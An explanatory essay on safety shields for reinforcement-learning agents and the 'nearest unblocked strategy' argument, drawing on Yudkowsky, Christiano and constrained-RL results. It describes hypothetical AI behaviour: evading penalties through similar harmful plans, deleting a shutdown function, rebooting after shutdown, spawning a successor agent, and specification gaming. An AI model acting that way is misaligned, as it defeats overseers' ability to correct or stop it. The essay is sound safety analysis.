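# Nearest unblocked strategies: how optimizing agents respond to a fixed safety specification

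## What a safety shield does and what it guarantees

A safety shield is a component between an artificial agent and the world that checks the agent's choice of action and removes or replaces any action that would break a written safety rule. Engineers usually compute it in advance from the rule (the *safety specification*) and a simplified description of how the world responds to actions (the *environment model*). Shields began in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error, and much of the later work extends or relaxes its construction.

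Shields are a good test of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, a long-running worry about capable AI systems. An optimizer is any process that searches for the plan that scores highest on a given measure. The argument is that if a rule bars an optimizer's best plan, the optimizer moves to the best plan still permitted, which is often similar to the first and equally harmful. A shield's guarantee is a theorem with stated premises, so we can ask exactly which premise would have to fail for a harmful plan to get through.

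### An agent that learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a world one step at a time. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and a *transition* carries the world to a new state, partly by chance. The agent then receives a number, the reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that makes the expected *return* as large as possible:

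R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count.

That formula does not include safety. The agent also has to try actions, including bad ones, to learn what they do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that even a trained agent using the best behaviour it has learned may choose an unsafe action.

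### From a rule to a shield

A safety specification states that something bad never happens. Technically, any violation must be detectable after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety specification, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because a drone that is still in the air after any finite number of steps could arrive later.

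Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as an example. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The agent controls the valve and must save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that each new valve setting last at least three seconds to reduce wear on the valve. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the overflow rule is written G(level < 100), where G means "at every moment".

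To build the shield, a program first translates the specification into an automaton, a finite diagram of states and arrows that follows events second by second and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. The tank's automaton must track how recently the valve switched. The environment model is a second automaton, which records the water levels that can follow from each level and valve setting. It omits the heater and the energy bill because the rule does not depend on them. Leaving them out makes the calculation feasible. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that the work of computing a shield ahead of time grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions.

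The program then combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the agent. The environment chooses what happens next from what the model allows. The agent chooses the valve setting and wins if the game never reaches the specification's error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The program solves it by working backwards from the unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the game into the unsafe set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside this region.

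Working backwards from violations lets a shield block an action while there is still time to prevent one. A monitor that reacted only at the point of violation would be too late, like a driver who brakes at the edge of a cliff. In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which as much as 6 litres may flow in and none flow out. Opening it at 93 litres therefore leads to at most 99, but opening it at 94 could lead to 100, which breaks the rule.

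Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice. A *preemptive* shield (or pre-shield) gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield (or post-shield) lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. It works even on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But if the agent's unsafe choice is credited with the reward for the substituted action, the agent never learns to avoid the unsafe one, and Alshiekh and colleagues remark that unsafe choices may well be part of its optimal policy. In that case the shield doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it has to stay on permanently.

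### Minimum interference

A shield that blocked every action would be safe but useless, so Alshiekh and colleagues require *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield may forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety. They prove that their construction meets this requirement. Whenever the shield blocks an action, there is a possible world, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which taking that action creates a nonzero chance of violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to individual interventions. Each must be necessary, meaning that without it some disturbance could push the system out of the region where the shield can protect it.

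Minimal interference is good for performance, but it also means the shield allows any action that the specification and the model together do not rule out. The shield therefore leaves no margin for anything the engineers forgot.

A shield can guarantee both full safety and minimum interference when the rule is absolute, meaning that the bad event must never happen. Many real systems cannot meet such a rule, so their engineers try to keep the probability of the bad event below a threshold instead. The usual shield for this purpose computes the risk of each action by assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the set of permitted actions in state s as {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}, where δ is the threshold. However, an agent can take a permitted risk at every step. The *Communications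 of the ACM* review gives a four-step example in which the shield approves each risky action but the risk of the whole run exceeds the threshold.

Better design cannot entirely remove this difficulty. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two equally likely states, each with a risky action that leads to disaster. If the probability of disaster may be at most one half, a policy that takes the risky action in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is not. The shield's only information is the state the agent reached, which doesn't reveal which policy the agent is following, so the shield must either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

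### Why not simply punish unsafe actions?

The obvious alternative to a shield is a penalty, a large negative reward for breaking the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the environment, a large enough penalty makes every unsafe action worth less than every safe one, so the optimal policy always acts safely. But the proof covers only the optimal policy, which an agent still learning has not yet found.

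The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. According to *ROSARL* (2023), agents may still enter unsafe states if the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large slows learning. Alshiekh and colleagues saw a similar problem with a robot in a 9-by-9 grid of walls and bombs. The unshielded robot with large penalties never reached the maximum reward, while the shielded one did.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a more basic objection, which is that a penalty with a fixed weight trades the task off against the rule when the engineer wanted a limit. In their example, minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a set level, no weight produces the right answer. Any weight under 1 yields a solution that ignores the limit, and any weight over 1 yields one that goes further below the limit than necessary and does much worse on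 the task. They accept penalties for soft preferences but not for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable. Under a penalty, an agent can still do better by breaking the rule if the gain is large enough, whereas a shield blocks the action regardless of what it would have earned.

### The exact guarantee

For a shield with an absolute rule, the result of Alshiekh and colleagues comes to this: **every run that agent, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the safety specification, provided the environment model covers everything the real environment can do.**

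The run starts in the winning region. From any winning state, whatever the environment does within the model, at least one action leads to another winning state, and the shield permits only such actions. This proves that the agent always has a permitted action, and that the run can reach the specification's error state only if the environment has already behaved in a way the model excludes.

The model can be crude, but it must include everything relevant to the rule that can happen. It may also include things that never happen, though this makes the shield more restrictive. The guarantee also depends on the shield receiving correct information about the relevant facts. As the review observes, a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

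The best thing about shields is that the theorem holds however capable the agent is, and engineers need not understand how the agent works. Experiments support the guarantee where the model is sound. When Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated car around a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Even a very capable agent can cause harm only if one of the theorem's premises is false.

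### Two places where it can fail

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that formal proofs about software leave open. A proof can show that a program meets its stated requirements in every situation the model admits, but not that the requirements capture what people wanted (the requirement gap) or that the model matches the world (the model gap). The paper argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. For shields, *specification gap* is a better name for the first.

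**The specification gap** is the difference between what the safety specification permits and what its designers would accept. Suppose the tank's heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly empty. An agent rewarded for saving energy would keep the level below ten litres. The shield would still enforce its specification, since the tank would never run dry and the valve would never switch too fast, but the household would have almost no hot water. The designers didn't require the tank to hold a useful amount of hot water because they didn't think they needed to say so.

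A related study suggests that having a second person review a specification is a weak safeguard against such omissions. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would keep the team safe and win the game. With three possible answers to each question, participants were right 45% of the time on average. They did worst when a specification allowed losing plans, which is the case most relevant here, and were wrong more often than right. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but people were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Only 13 participants rated themselves familiar with the field, and all the participants were reading rules that someone else had written, so the study does not show how often experts write bad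 specifications.

**The model gap** is the difference between the environment model and the world the agent acts in. The tank's model caps the inflow at 2 litres per second. If the water company raises the pressure and the inflow becomes 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres. Three seconds later, with nobody drawing water, the tank holds 102 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the shield in the game used to construct it, and they call the resulting state the "paradise state". This convention is right for the proof, since the shield's guarantee covers only worlds that fit its model. Taken literally, though, it means that once the world departs from the model, the shield permits every action, because every move from the paradise state counts as winning.

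Engineers sometimes make such assumptions knowingly. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. For simplicity, the model assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports driving-simulator experiments in which a cautious model matched reality most of the time, which was good enough in those tests, although the theorem requires the model to match reality all of the time.

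A *miss* is a harmful plan that the shield permits through either gap. Misses resemble a familiar problem with rewards called *specification gaming*, in which an agent scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Specification gaming*. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

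## The original argument and the conditions it needs

The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument comes from Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and several colleagues wrote its alignment pages in about 2015 to 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky criticizes the practice of repairing AI systems by adding a penalty for each bad behaviour that programmers see or foresee. Suppose the AI ranks plan X highest, and the penalty covers everything the programmers think of as X. The next-best plan may then be X′, the plan most like X that does not trigger the penalty.

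Yudkowsky was writing about penalties inside an AI's own goals. A shield is outside the agent, so only some steps of his argument apply to it.

### The happiness example

The example starts with an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a function over the states of human brains. Yudkowsky assumes that the programmers gave the AI the goal they intended, that they can see its plans before it acts, and that it is not yet intelligent enough to stop them from editing its goals. He wants to show that the problem arises even under these favorable conditions.

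At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. It can now think of giving people heroin, which scores far better than jokes. The programmers catch this plan in time and add a penalty of 100 utilons (units of the quantity the AI maximizes) for any event that counts as the AI giving heroin to humans.

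The AI gets slightly smarter, and its best plan is now to give people cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, so the AI tries to invent one that is not on it. After some work, the programmers penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine that will do it. They penalize using machines, and it plans to pay humans to do it. They penalize all involuntary drugging, with an exception so that the AI doesn't try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When they penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage.

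Everything seems fine as the AI improves to the point where people can no longer edit it if it resists. It then finds that it could alter human brains to make them produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The AI in this story is not malicious. An earlier draft of the page, preserved on LessWrong, explains that the AI has no hidden preference for drugging people. The programmers removed its top-ranked plan, and the next one happened to share the features they disliked. Yudkowsky also concedes that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users, never deceived them and always let them edit it, but he would not want to rely on that.

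### One round in symbols

Yudkowsky writes Uᵢ for the AI's utility function in round i, Xᵢ for the undesirable optimum it reaches, and Pᵢ for the penalty the programmers devise in response. Adding the penalty produces the next utility function:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

If Oᵢ stands for the set of plans the AI can conceive of in round i, one round consists of three maximizations:

- Xᵢ is the best plan in Oᵢ according to Uᵢ. The programmers dislike it.
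- Xᵢ* is the best plan in Oᵢ according to Uᵢ₊₁. It looks acceptable.
- Xᵢ₊₁ is the best plan in the larger set Oᵢ₊₁ according to Uᵢ₊₁. The programmers dislike it too, and it differs from Xᵢ by about as much as it takes to escape Pᵢ.

Suppose telling jokes is worth 10 and administering heroin 90. The penalty lowers heroin to −10, so the AI tells jokes. Then it learns enough to consider administering cocaine, which is worth 85 and carries no penalty, so it does that instead.

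The programmers' repair passed its test, but they could only test it on the plans the AI could think of at the time. The AI's good behaviour was evidence of how Uᵢ₊₁ ranks those plans, but very weak evidence of how it would rank new ones.

A penalty can also fail because it is too small. If heroin had been worth 150, the AI would have chosen it despite the penalty of 100, because 50 is still better than 10. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), treats this as a separate problem. Here the AI breaks the constraint instead of finding a way around it that still complies. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would stop the AI from choosing heroin at 150 but would have no effect on cocaine.

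### The three conditions

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions for a patch to fail this way, and he uses tic-tac-toe and chess to show what happens when one of them is missing.

The AI has to choose its plans by their consequences, or by some other search in which whatever made X rank highly can also make a similar X′ rank highly. If heroin ranks highly because it produces a certain brain state, anything else that produces that state will rank highly too. A program that looks up its moves in a fixed table doesn't meet this condition, because deleting one entry doesn't put another in its place. A game-playing program that searches ahead meets it in both tic-tac-toe and chess, so this condition alone can't be what makes the real world dangerous. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can meet it even if it never plans ahead, because training is a search for behaviour that earns reward.

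The domain also has to be too rich for people to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of X. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet this condition. If a program's utility function penalizes playing in the center, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that the penalty excludes what its author meant to exclude. No other square is a full substitute for the center, which lies on four winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each side square on two.

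Alignment Forum's *rich domain* defines richness relative to human intelligence. In a rich domain, people cannot search out all the best strategies or easily prove from the known mechanics that some event will never happen. The entry also sketches a spectrum of richness, on which real-world tic-tac-toe comes after "logical" Go, the abstract game consisting only of legal moves, because people can win a physical game by other means. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win at real chess that include annoying the opponent, offering candy as a bribe, switching pieces while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

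The page's title includes the words "almost all", but its working claim is weaker. It recommends assigning a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence whose options are not extremely narrow could use strategies people cannot foresee. That probability is more than enough for a safety argument, but it falls far short of showing that a neighbouring loophole always exists.

The remaining condition is that people have no exact statement of what is valuable in the domain. Chess, unlike the real world, does not meet this condition. Human players cannot identify the winning move in most positions, but a program can identify exactly which final positions are wins by testing for checkmate, so nobody needs to keep adding rules about which positions are good.

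Human happiness has no precise criterion like checkmate in chess. Yudkowsky compares the problem to the word "poisonous", which is a simple idea to a person even though the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in a weird, worthless way" feels like one instruction because the human concept of "worthless" already condenses many distinctions. The instruction would be enough for an AI that had that full concept, but for an AI without it, a few examples marked "not what we meant" leave most of the boundary unspecified.

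Yudkowsky adds a complication to the chess case. Suppose an early, weak program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. This can happen even though checkmate is exactly defined, so a single substitution requires only that the cause of the bad choice survive the patch. Chess programmers can correct their program's judgement by checking it against wins and losses. The substitutions continue in the happiness story because the programmers there have no such standard of value, only their own reactions to each new plan.

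The condition about value has held up less well than the other two. In Yudkowsky's story, programmers write categories by hand. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human text, and Carlsmith points out that they must grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. A modern model might well recognize the cocaine plan as the same mistake as the heroin plan. But Carlsmith also notes that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. The model's understanding is also of little help to engineers who write a shield's specification in temporal logic, because they can refer only to quantities they have defined, such as a water level.

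### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* names the wider pattern. Someone who calls a problem patch-resistant predicts that most simple fixes will make it reappear somewhere else. The term is a warning against naive solutions and does not imply that the problem is unsolvable. Yudkowsky attributes most alleged cases to one of two sources.

One source of the problem is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function because it will achieve more if it keeps running. The programmers then penalize deleting or obstructing the function by a million points, so the AI lets the shutdown finish but adds code that reboots it afterwards. When they penalize operating after a shutdown, it builds a separate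 agent to carry on its work while it is technically off.

The other source of the problem is the complexity of value. In a hypothetical example, an AI with the goal of increasing smiles proposes attaching metal pins to people's lips. The programmers change the goal to producing the brain states that usually cause smiles, and the AI proposes giving people heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that raise the body's own opiates. They explain that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. In each case, the outcome that maximizes the simple goal differs from the one that best fits the complicated human concept of happiness.

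These sources call for different remedies. A better account of human values would help with the smiling AI, but the shutdown problem arises for almost any goal the AI might have. Carlsmith points out that, on the traditional argument, even an AI with ideal values and moral scruples would find a virtuous way to take over the world. He does not accept this prediction. It assumes that the AI has so many routes to power that closing some of them makes no difference, and he thinks developers of moderately capable systems may be able to close enough of them to prevent a takeover.

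These stories are all invented, so they show how patching could fail but not how often it does. The historical parallel on the same page is better evidence, though it concerns a different problem. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for reasoning about a burglar alarm. An alarm suggests a burglar, but an earthquake can also set off an alarm, so an alarm during an earthquake doesn't suggest a burglar. To handle such exceptions, the researchers devised increasingly intricate "nonmonotonic logics", and the special cases multiplied. Bayesian networks, which represent what causes what, later captured the same reasoning compactly.

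A growing list of exceptions may be a sign of the wrong representation, and the list can stop growing once somebody finds a better one. Yudkowsky doubts that human value as a whole has a compact representation, because getting one part of it right does not make the other parts right. But he hopes to find a set of safety properties that do have simple cores and together make a powerful system safe. For example, "the level stays below 100 litres" has a simpler core than "the household has enough hot water at a reasonable price".

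### Christiano's reply

In comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, agrees with most of this argument but reads it as a refutation of one approach, in which a system maximizes an explicit goal while ad hoc penalties rule out the bad solutions. Such a system looks "totally doomed" to him, for this and many other reasons. Anyone who wants something that cannot be explicitly defined, he argues, has to build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. He expects reasonable people to spend most of their time on designs that either work or fail for subtler reasons, and he suspects that AI researchers who dismiss the problem often hold much the same view.

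*Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes Christiano's own alternative. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur would need no list of drugs, because Hugh would presumably give both the heroin plan and the cocaine plan terrible ratings. Christiano also expects errors in this design to be mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave lackadaisically rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

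In reply, Yudkowsky tries to locate the disagreement by asking whether the advanced agents that matter will be "consequentialists or take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thinks they will, and he bets that approval-directed agents will too, once somebody works out the design in detail.

Christiano's essay partly supports this objection. Taking the action with the highest expected rating is a maximization, and he acknowledges that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano's remedy is for Arthur to choose even internal reasoning steps by asking what Hugh would approve of. He writes that probably the most important follow-up question is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

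Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more about maximization than their exchange suggests. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano grants that there is probably no reward function developers could train on that we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, and rejects the idea that training must cope with a drastic leap from low to high intelligence.

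The disagreement depends largely on whether the standard of judgement can keep up with the agent. In the happiness story it cannot, because the AI's options keep growing while the programmers have to add each penalty themselves, and eventually they lose the ability to make edits. If Hugh's judgement improves as fast as Arthur's, Arthur may never find a bad plan that Hugh would approve of. Christiano's hope does not apply to a fixed safety specification, because the specification does not improve.

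Christiano also predicts in his comment that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes one thing minus a list of exceptions. That prediction has not held up well for ordinary systems. *RLVP* (2026) describes training agents with a reward for the outcome and penalties for specific, machine-checkable actions, such as running a destructive command. Agents trained on the penalty alone learned to do nothing useful. The full method, which also gives credit for complying and includes demonstrations of compliant behaviour, reliably produced high task success with almost no violations.

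This is good evidence that penalties can suppress the actions they cover. But counting violations does not show whether an agent has found something equally bad that the penalty does not cover. Christiano could also fairly reply that engineers can define task completion, and that he was talking about goals they cannot define.

### From penalties to shields

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, presents the problem in a form closer to shielding. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, programmers who dislike a behaviour can either modify the reward or leave it alone and require the AI to maximize it subject to constraints. Armstrong considers the two cases similar. With O for the plans open to the agent and S for the plans a shield permits, they look like this:

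- Penalty: choose the plan in O with the highest U + P.
- Shield: choose the plan in both O and S with the highest U.

A shield removes the problem of weight, whether heroin is worth 150 or 15 million. Carlsmith worries that once an AI starts to think in new terms, its concept of lying might no longer fit the world, so its scruples would not apply where they should. A shield applies its own definitions, so what counts as "overflow" stays the same however the agent's thinking changes.

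Carlsmith gives another reason to expect more from a filter than from a goal. An honest person makes sure that what they do is honest enough and then decides on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Small errors in a concept used as a filter should matter less than small errors in a goal that an AI pursues to the extreme. For example, a tank shield that enforced a limit of 99 litres when its designers wanted 100 would do no damage.

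But the central step of Yudkowsky's argument applies in full to shields. A shield filters plans without changing their scores, so the agent still picks the highest-scoring plan that passes, even if that plan is harmful. Carlsmith himself compares constraints on an AI's motives to restrictions on its options, and says that an AI pursuing long-term goals will tend to find holes in the constraints.

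Greater intelligence widens the agent's options only by making it better at combining the two valve settings it has, and the shield's calculation already covers every combination within its model. The tank's 602-state game is like logical tic-tac-toe because a program can work through all of it. The physical tank, with its sensor and pipes, is more like a real chess match. Greater intelligence can therefore add to the danger only through the specification gap or the model gap.

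The happiness story contains examples of both. The machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign are new routes to the same event, people taking heroin. Cocaine, the unlisted drug and the altered brains are different events. If engineers wrote a specification about the event ("nobody takes heroin") instead of the AI's own act, the shield would work backwards from that event and block every route in its model, without needing a separate patch for each one. Routes missing from the model would stay open because of the model gap, as would cocaine because of the specification gap.

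Even this partial success would be hard to achieve. A shield that enforces an absolute rule must work however the environment behaves, and some people take heroin without encouragement. No action by the AI could rule that out, so the winning region would be empty and no shield could be built. The engineers would have to narrow the rule to heroin use that the AI brings about, then decide whether paying someone or advertising counts, which is where the programmers in the story ran into trouble. The tank's designers don't face this question, because in their model water enters only through the valve that the agent controls.

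## Why the best permitted plan often resembles the forbidden one

An agent behind a shield takes the highest-scoring plan that the shield permits. The word "nearest" adds the claim that this plan will resemble the forbidden one. Arbital opens with the weaker claim that it *may*, but in its account of a typical round, the new plan "makes the minimum adjustment necessary to evade" the penalty.

An optimizer chooses a plan by its score, regardless of how closely it resembles the forbidden one. It will end up with a similar plan only if similar plans have similar scores and no dissimilar plan scores better.

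### A car under a speed limit

Suppose a self-driving car earns more reward the faster it goes, up to its top speed of 120. It endangers people above 30, but the engineers' rule forbids only speeds above 50. The car will drive at exactly 50, because going slower earns less and the shield that enforces the rule blocks anything faster. The shield adds no margin of its own because, under minimum interference, it intervenes only when the car would otherwise break the rule.

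The general problem is:

maximize R(x) subject to g(x) ≤ d

Here x is the plan, R is the reward, g is the quantity that the rule limits, and d is the limit. For the car, R(x) and g(x) both equal the speed x, and d is 50. The limit is a *binding constraint* if the agent's best plan without it would break it, as driving at 120 would. If the reward peaked at 45 instead, perhaps because the car was rewarded for saving fuel, the limit would not bind, and the car would drive at 45 with or without it, which is still too fast.

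When a constraint binds, the best permitted plan normally lies on the boundary, where g(x) = d. If a plan uses less than the full limit, every small change to it is also permitted. It can therefore be the best permitted plan only if no small change raises the reward, which means it is at a peak of R. If R has only one peak and the rule forbids it, the best permitted plan must use the whole limit.

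For smooth functions, the solution also satisfies the *multiplier condition*:

∇R(x) = λ∇g(x), with λ ≥ 0 and λ(g(x) − d) = 0

The symbol ∇ is the slope of a function in every direction at once. The equation means that the reward and the limited quantity rise fastest in the same direction, so no small change to the plan gains reward without using more of the limit. The multiplier λ is the reward the agent would gain for each unit the engineers relaxed the limit. The last part means either the agent has used up the limit or λ is zero. For the car, λ is 1, since a limit of 51 would give it one more unit of reward.

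The car's choice of 50 is a miss, because that speed is both permitted and harmful. It is also the permitted speed closest to 120, so "nearest" is accurate here.

### When the limit applies to an average

Many training methods limit the average cost of an agent's behaviour over whole runs, where "cost" is a number that counts unsafe events. The agent may then do the unsafe thing sometimes. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best policy for such a problem with finitely many states and actions and one limit. It always takes the same action in a given state, except that in at most one state it may choose at random between two. If the limit binds, the odds of that random choice make the average cost exactly equal to the limit. (They set aside the special case in which a policy without any randomness happens to hit the limit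 exactly.)

Suppose a hospital robot can cross a crowded ward, for a reward of 10 and an expected harm of 4, or take a detour, for a reward of 6 and no harm. Its average harm may not exceed 1. The best permitted policy is to cross the ward on a quarter of its trips, which gives an average harm of 1 and an average reward of 7.

"Nearest unblocked strategy" is an odd description of this, because the robot still uses the objectionable plan as often as the limit allows instead of switching to a similar one. A shield that enforced an absolute rule against crossing the ward would leave only the detour.

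### Robots that settle at the limit

Trained agents often do end up at the boundary. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trained six simulated robots to move under a speed limit. They based each limit on half the speed that an unconstrained agent had reached after a million samples of training, so the limits were well below what the robots could do. These were the results for their own training method:

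| Robot | Cost limit | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 102.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 152.36 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 81.84 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 81.27 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 18.63 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 25.29 |

Four of the six finished within about 1% of the limit. In two other tasks, robots had to circle a point while staying inside a region narrower than the circle. The limit was 50, and both finished at 49.9.

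The training method partly explains this. It puts a weight on cost that rises when the robot is over the limit and falls when it is under, which steers the robot towards the limit. But the weight cannot fall below zero, so a robot that had nothing to gain from more speed would have stayed well under the limit.

More recent results are less uniform. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) trained agents on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Five of the tasks penalized speeding. In tasks of this kind, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a threshold speed (*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, 2025), so the limit allows an average of 25 speeding steps per run. In the other four tasks, agents incurred costs for entering unsafe areas.

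On five of the nine tasks, the agents finished with costs between 23.4 and 24.5. On the other four, they finished between 4.8 and 18.0, well short of the limit. The mathematics describes the best possible policy, which training may not find, so these results don't contradict it. On HalfCheetah, for instance, the new method had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. But an agent that leaves some of its allowance unused may not lose much return. On Hopper, the new method's agents had a cost of only 7.1 and still had a higher average return than rivals that came much closer to the limit.

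Changing the limit is a more direct test of whether it binds. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) did this in *HASARD*, using a set of tasks they built in the video game *Doom*. Their agents kept close to whatever cost budget they were given, and tighter budgets led to lower rewards, as expected when the multiplier is positive.

An agent at the boundary has no margin for error in how its costs are measured. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that costs in these problems tend to be very uneven because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger a moment later. They find that a standard way of learning costs from human comparisons misses these rare, high-cost runs and so underestimates the average cost. An agent that appears to be exactly at its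 limit may therefore be over it.

### A better road elsewhere

Suppose a delivery van's best route is a shortcut across a school playground, worth 10, and the engineers forbid it. A path along the edge of the playground is worth 7, and a motorway on the other side of town is worth 9.5, so the van takes the motorway. The rule was a binding constraint, since the van would otherwise have used the shortcut, but the claim about "nearest" plans is false here because the new route has almost nothing in common with the old one.

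The boundary argument also fails, because it depends on the reward having only one peak. The motorway is a second peak, and the rule doesn't block it.

Suppose the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between plans, and some permitted plan lies within a distance ε of the forbidden favourite X. Then the agent can get a reward of at least R(X) − Lε. If every distant plan scores less than this, the agent will stay near X. Otherwise, it may find an equal or better score elsewhere, even though similar plans have similar scores.

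The best permitted plan is also the one nearest to the forbidden plan if the reward falls with the square of the distance from the forbidden plan, at the same rate in every direction. Few real rewards are that regular. For a van, arriving an hour late may reduce the reward a lot, while taking a different road barely changes it.

Agents may also arrive at similar plans because of how they learn. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, let each training update change the policy only slightly. A van that learned the shortcut before the engineers banned it, and then adjusted its route a little at a time, might settle on the path beside the playground, because every small change from there makes things worse and the motorway is many changes away. A planner that compared all the roads at once would choose the motorway. So an agent's new plan may closely resemble its old one because its search was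 limited, and we should expect stronger optimizers to be less likely to settle on nearby plans.

Even an agent that learns gradually does not always make the smallest adjustment. In Remedy Rush, one of the *Doom* tasks, an agent collects health items, and picking up harmful ones counts toward a safety limit. Tomilin and colleagues mapped the agent's movements during training. It first learned a risky strategy with high rewards. It then became overly cautious and restricted its movements to get under the limit, and only later returned to high rewards while staying within it.

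### Near in what respect?

Two plans can be similar in their actions, their consequences, or their value to the agent, and plans that are similar in one of these ways often differ in the others. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument requires only that the permitted plan share the *harmful* consequence of the forbidden one.

A permitted plan can cause the same harm as the forbidden one without involving similar actions, and similar actions do not guarantee similar harm. In the happiness story, an advertising campaign for heroin is nothing like an injection, but people end up taking heroin either way. Crossing a railway line just before a train arrives involves the same movements as crossing just after it has passed, but only the first is dangerous. Arbital's claim about "minimum adjustment" is therefore stronger than its argument requires, and its own example does not support it.

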